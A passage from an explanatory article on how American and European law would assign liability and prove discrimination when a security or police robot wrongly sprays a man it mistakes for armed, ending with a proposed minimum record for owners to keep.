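Comparing groups also requires recording which group each person belongs to. In Europe, race, religion and health are special categories of personal data, which organisations generally may not process without a specific legal ground. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, widened one such ground. Companies that make AI systems and organisations that use them may now, in exceptional cases, process this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

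The conditions protect privacy but make unfairness harder to prove. The company may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be adequate. No other party may have access, which seems to rule out giving the raw data to the injured man's expert. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, so correcting the bias may remove the best evidence of past unfairness. For most organisations that use AI, the provision permits such checks but doesn't require them.

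An owner can reduce the conflict by sampling. The robot counts everyone it scans and keeps each person's score without a picture. It also saves images of about a thousand randomly chosen encounters. Reviewers note each person's apparent group and delete the image, leaving only totals. A sample of that size estimates a group's share of the passers-by to within about three percentage points. The totals would distinguish between the two possibilities in the example, but they can't show whether people behaved alike, so the owner would still need matched-pair tests.

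### American law

A person who accuses American police of excessive force usually sues under a federal civil rights law. Individual officers can plead qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Courts commonly look for an earlier case with similar facts. Hardly any involve robots, so the operator in the car park has a good chance of immunity even if spraying the man was unconstitutional. But the Supreme Court held in *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002) that officials can have fair warning that their conduct is unlawful without a closely matching case. Spraying a man who is standing still and holding an umbrella may be so obviously unlawful that no such case is needed.

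FindLaw asks who is liable when a police robot hurts someone through a technical glitch. The Constitution may offer the victim very little protection. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court held that police seize a person only when they stop him by means they have applied intentionally. If a software fault had made the robot spray the man without anyone's approval, the city could argue that there was no seizure and that constitutional limits on force did not apply. He would then have to rely on state law about negligence or defective products. The Kenwood students' suit against Omnilert may show how willing courts are to hold a software company liable.

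The city itself can't plead qualified immunity. But under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), it is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely because it employed the person at fault. A senior official's written order setting the threshold at 0.60 might count as policy. A technician's undocumented change probably would not. This gives a careless department a reason to keep fewer records.

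Discrimination is harder still to prove, because the U.S. Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires proof of intent. *Washington v. Davis* (1976) established that unequal effects are not enough, and *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) added that an official's knowledge of those effects is not enough either. The official must have chosen the policy at least partly because it would harm the group. The British police chiefs who returned to a lower face recognition threshold to get more leads would probably not have violated this standard, since the racial disparity was only a side effect.

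Statistics rarely prove intent to discriminate. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row in Georgia relied on a study showing that killers of white people were much more likely to be sentenced to death than killers of Black people. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was sound but ruled against him because it did not prove that anyone in his own case had acted out of prejudice. Such proof is even less likely with software, because a model can learn to treat hoods or dark skin as signs of danger without any engineer intending it. Intent would be easier to establish if the code explicitly added points for race, but few designers would do that.

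Federal funding rules once offered another legal route by barring police forces that took federal money from using methods with an unjustified unequal effect. After *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), only the government could enforce those rules, and the Justice Department repealed its own version in December 2025. A customer injured by a shopping centre's guards may find it easier to sue than someone injured by police, since guards rarely have immunity. But to win a race claim under the main federal law on private dealings, the customer must show that the guards would have acted differently if he had been of another race.

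Local policies can stop a bad deployment before anyone gets hurt. A 2021 California law requires police to get approval from elected local officials before using certain equipment, including remotely controlled robots, and to report each year on how they used it, complaints and any breaches of policy. The law led to the public debate over armed robots in San Francisco, and Isaacs and colleagues note that police in Oakland also sought authorisation for them. But the annual reports need not break incidents down by race, private owners are exempt, and a breach of the policy doesn't by itself entitle an injured person to compensation. Isaacs and colleagues call existing regulation of police robots "anemic".

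### European law

If the same thing happened in a European car park, the man's best claim would probably be against the companies that made the robot. A new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money they lose through the agent. A company can also be liable for faulty updates while it still controls the software, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The directive takes effect through national laws, and Januschewsky found that Austria's government had still not put a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

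The man would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect injured him. Once his claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. The model supplier can be liable too, as the maker of a component. If several companies are liable, he can claim the whole sum from any one of them and leave the companies to argue about their shares. That makes the pleas in the table much weaker, because he no longer has to work out which company was most at fault.

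The directive doesn't cover the police department or the operator, because neither made nor sold the product. One false alarm may not prove a defect, since nobody can expect a detector to be perfect. The directive's preamble states that discrimination alone does not trigger liability. If a robot wrongly blocked only Black shoppers but injured none of them, they would have no claim under the directive.

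A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault, including in discrimination cases, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Parliament has not agreed on whether to revive the rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that even the parties that usually support the Commission's president are divided.

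The EU's AI Act is designed to prevent harm, not to compensate people for it. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems. Their makers must check training data for bias, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that a person can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign trained people with real authority to oversee them, and must keep the logs for at least six months.

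These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A shortage of technical standards is part of the reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published only one of the standards.

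Many security robots may escape the duties even then. The list of sensitive uses includes remote face recognition and some police tools that assess whether a person is likely to offend. No entry plainly covers a gun detector, or a private patrol robot that labels people as loitering. Makers that have sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can also keep selling it without meeting the duties, as long as they don't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

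Even the Act's most detailed logging rule, which covers face recognition, would not reveal a disparity. The log must include the images that led to a match and the names of the people who checked it, but it need not include anything about people who walked past without a match. Those people were also missing from the records in *Bridges*.

Robots that count as machinery are treated differently because the amending regulation took machinery out of the AI Act's direct duties. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write similar requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026). Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the advantage for manufacturers, who should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

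In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that the change leaves people with less protection until the new rules arrive. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the software was at fault. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

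The Machinery Regulation requires some self-learning machines to record safety decisions and keep the data for a year. But the data is meant for national authorities checking compliance, so the rule gives an injured person no right to it. The regulation also excludes weapons and machines built specially for the police, so it probably does not cover the pepper-spray robot.

Bodies that enforce equality law have a better chance of seeing documents. Under the amended AI Act, they can ask the national market regulator for any records that companies keep under it, and the regulator can demand those records from the company. If a robot falls outside the Act's record-keeping duties, these bodies would have to rely on whatever powers they have under national law.

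### A minimum record

An owner who wants to be answerable has to keep more than the law requires. The owner of the robot in the car park would need to keep at least the following.

| What to keep | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Sensor data from a minute before the alarm until the force ends | Whether the umbrella looked like a gun, and whether the man had a warning and time to obey it |
| The score for every person scanned, including those left alone | How close the call was, and how often the robot flags harmless people |
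| The threshold, with every change and who asked for it | Whether the maker, installer or police made this alarm possible |
| The software version, including the supplier's model | Whether an update caused the error, and whether a tester can reproduce it |
| Each command and approval, with the time, the person and a copy of the screen | Whether a person or the software was in control, and what the operator could have known |
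| The outcome for everyone affected, and what the man was really holding | Who was hurt, and whether the alarm was false |
| A copy that the owner can't alter, held by an independent body | Whether the other records are complete |

The records have to last as long as the right to sue. The new Product Liability Directive gives people three years from when they know about the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the AI Act lets organisations delete logs after six months. A man who spends a year recovering before he sees a lawyer could find that the police have lawfully destroyed the evidence. The owner should keep the full record of any use of force, and of any alarm that someone complains about, until the deadline for a claim has passed. The owner can delete pictures of people whom the robot left alone within days, apart from the random sample, because the scores and counts are enough.

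An inspector or an equality body should be able to open the records without the owner's permission, because the owner is usually one of the parties under suspicion. The injured man and his expert should be able to see everything about his case, with other people's faces blurred. Companies will object that this exposes trade secrets, but courts regularly deal with that objection by restricting who may see the material and what they may do with it.

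The expert could run the saved software, with the same settings, on photographs of forty pairs of men, one Black and one white in each pair, standing where the injured man stood with the same umbrella under their arms. If the software raised many more alarms about the Black men, the injured man would have evidence about his own injury that a count of past alarms could not provide.
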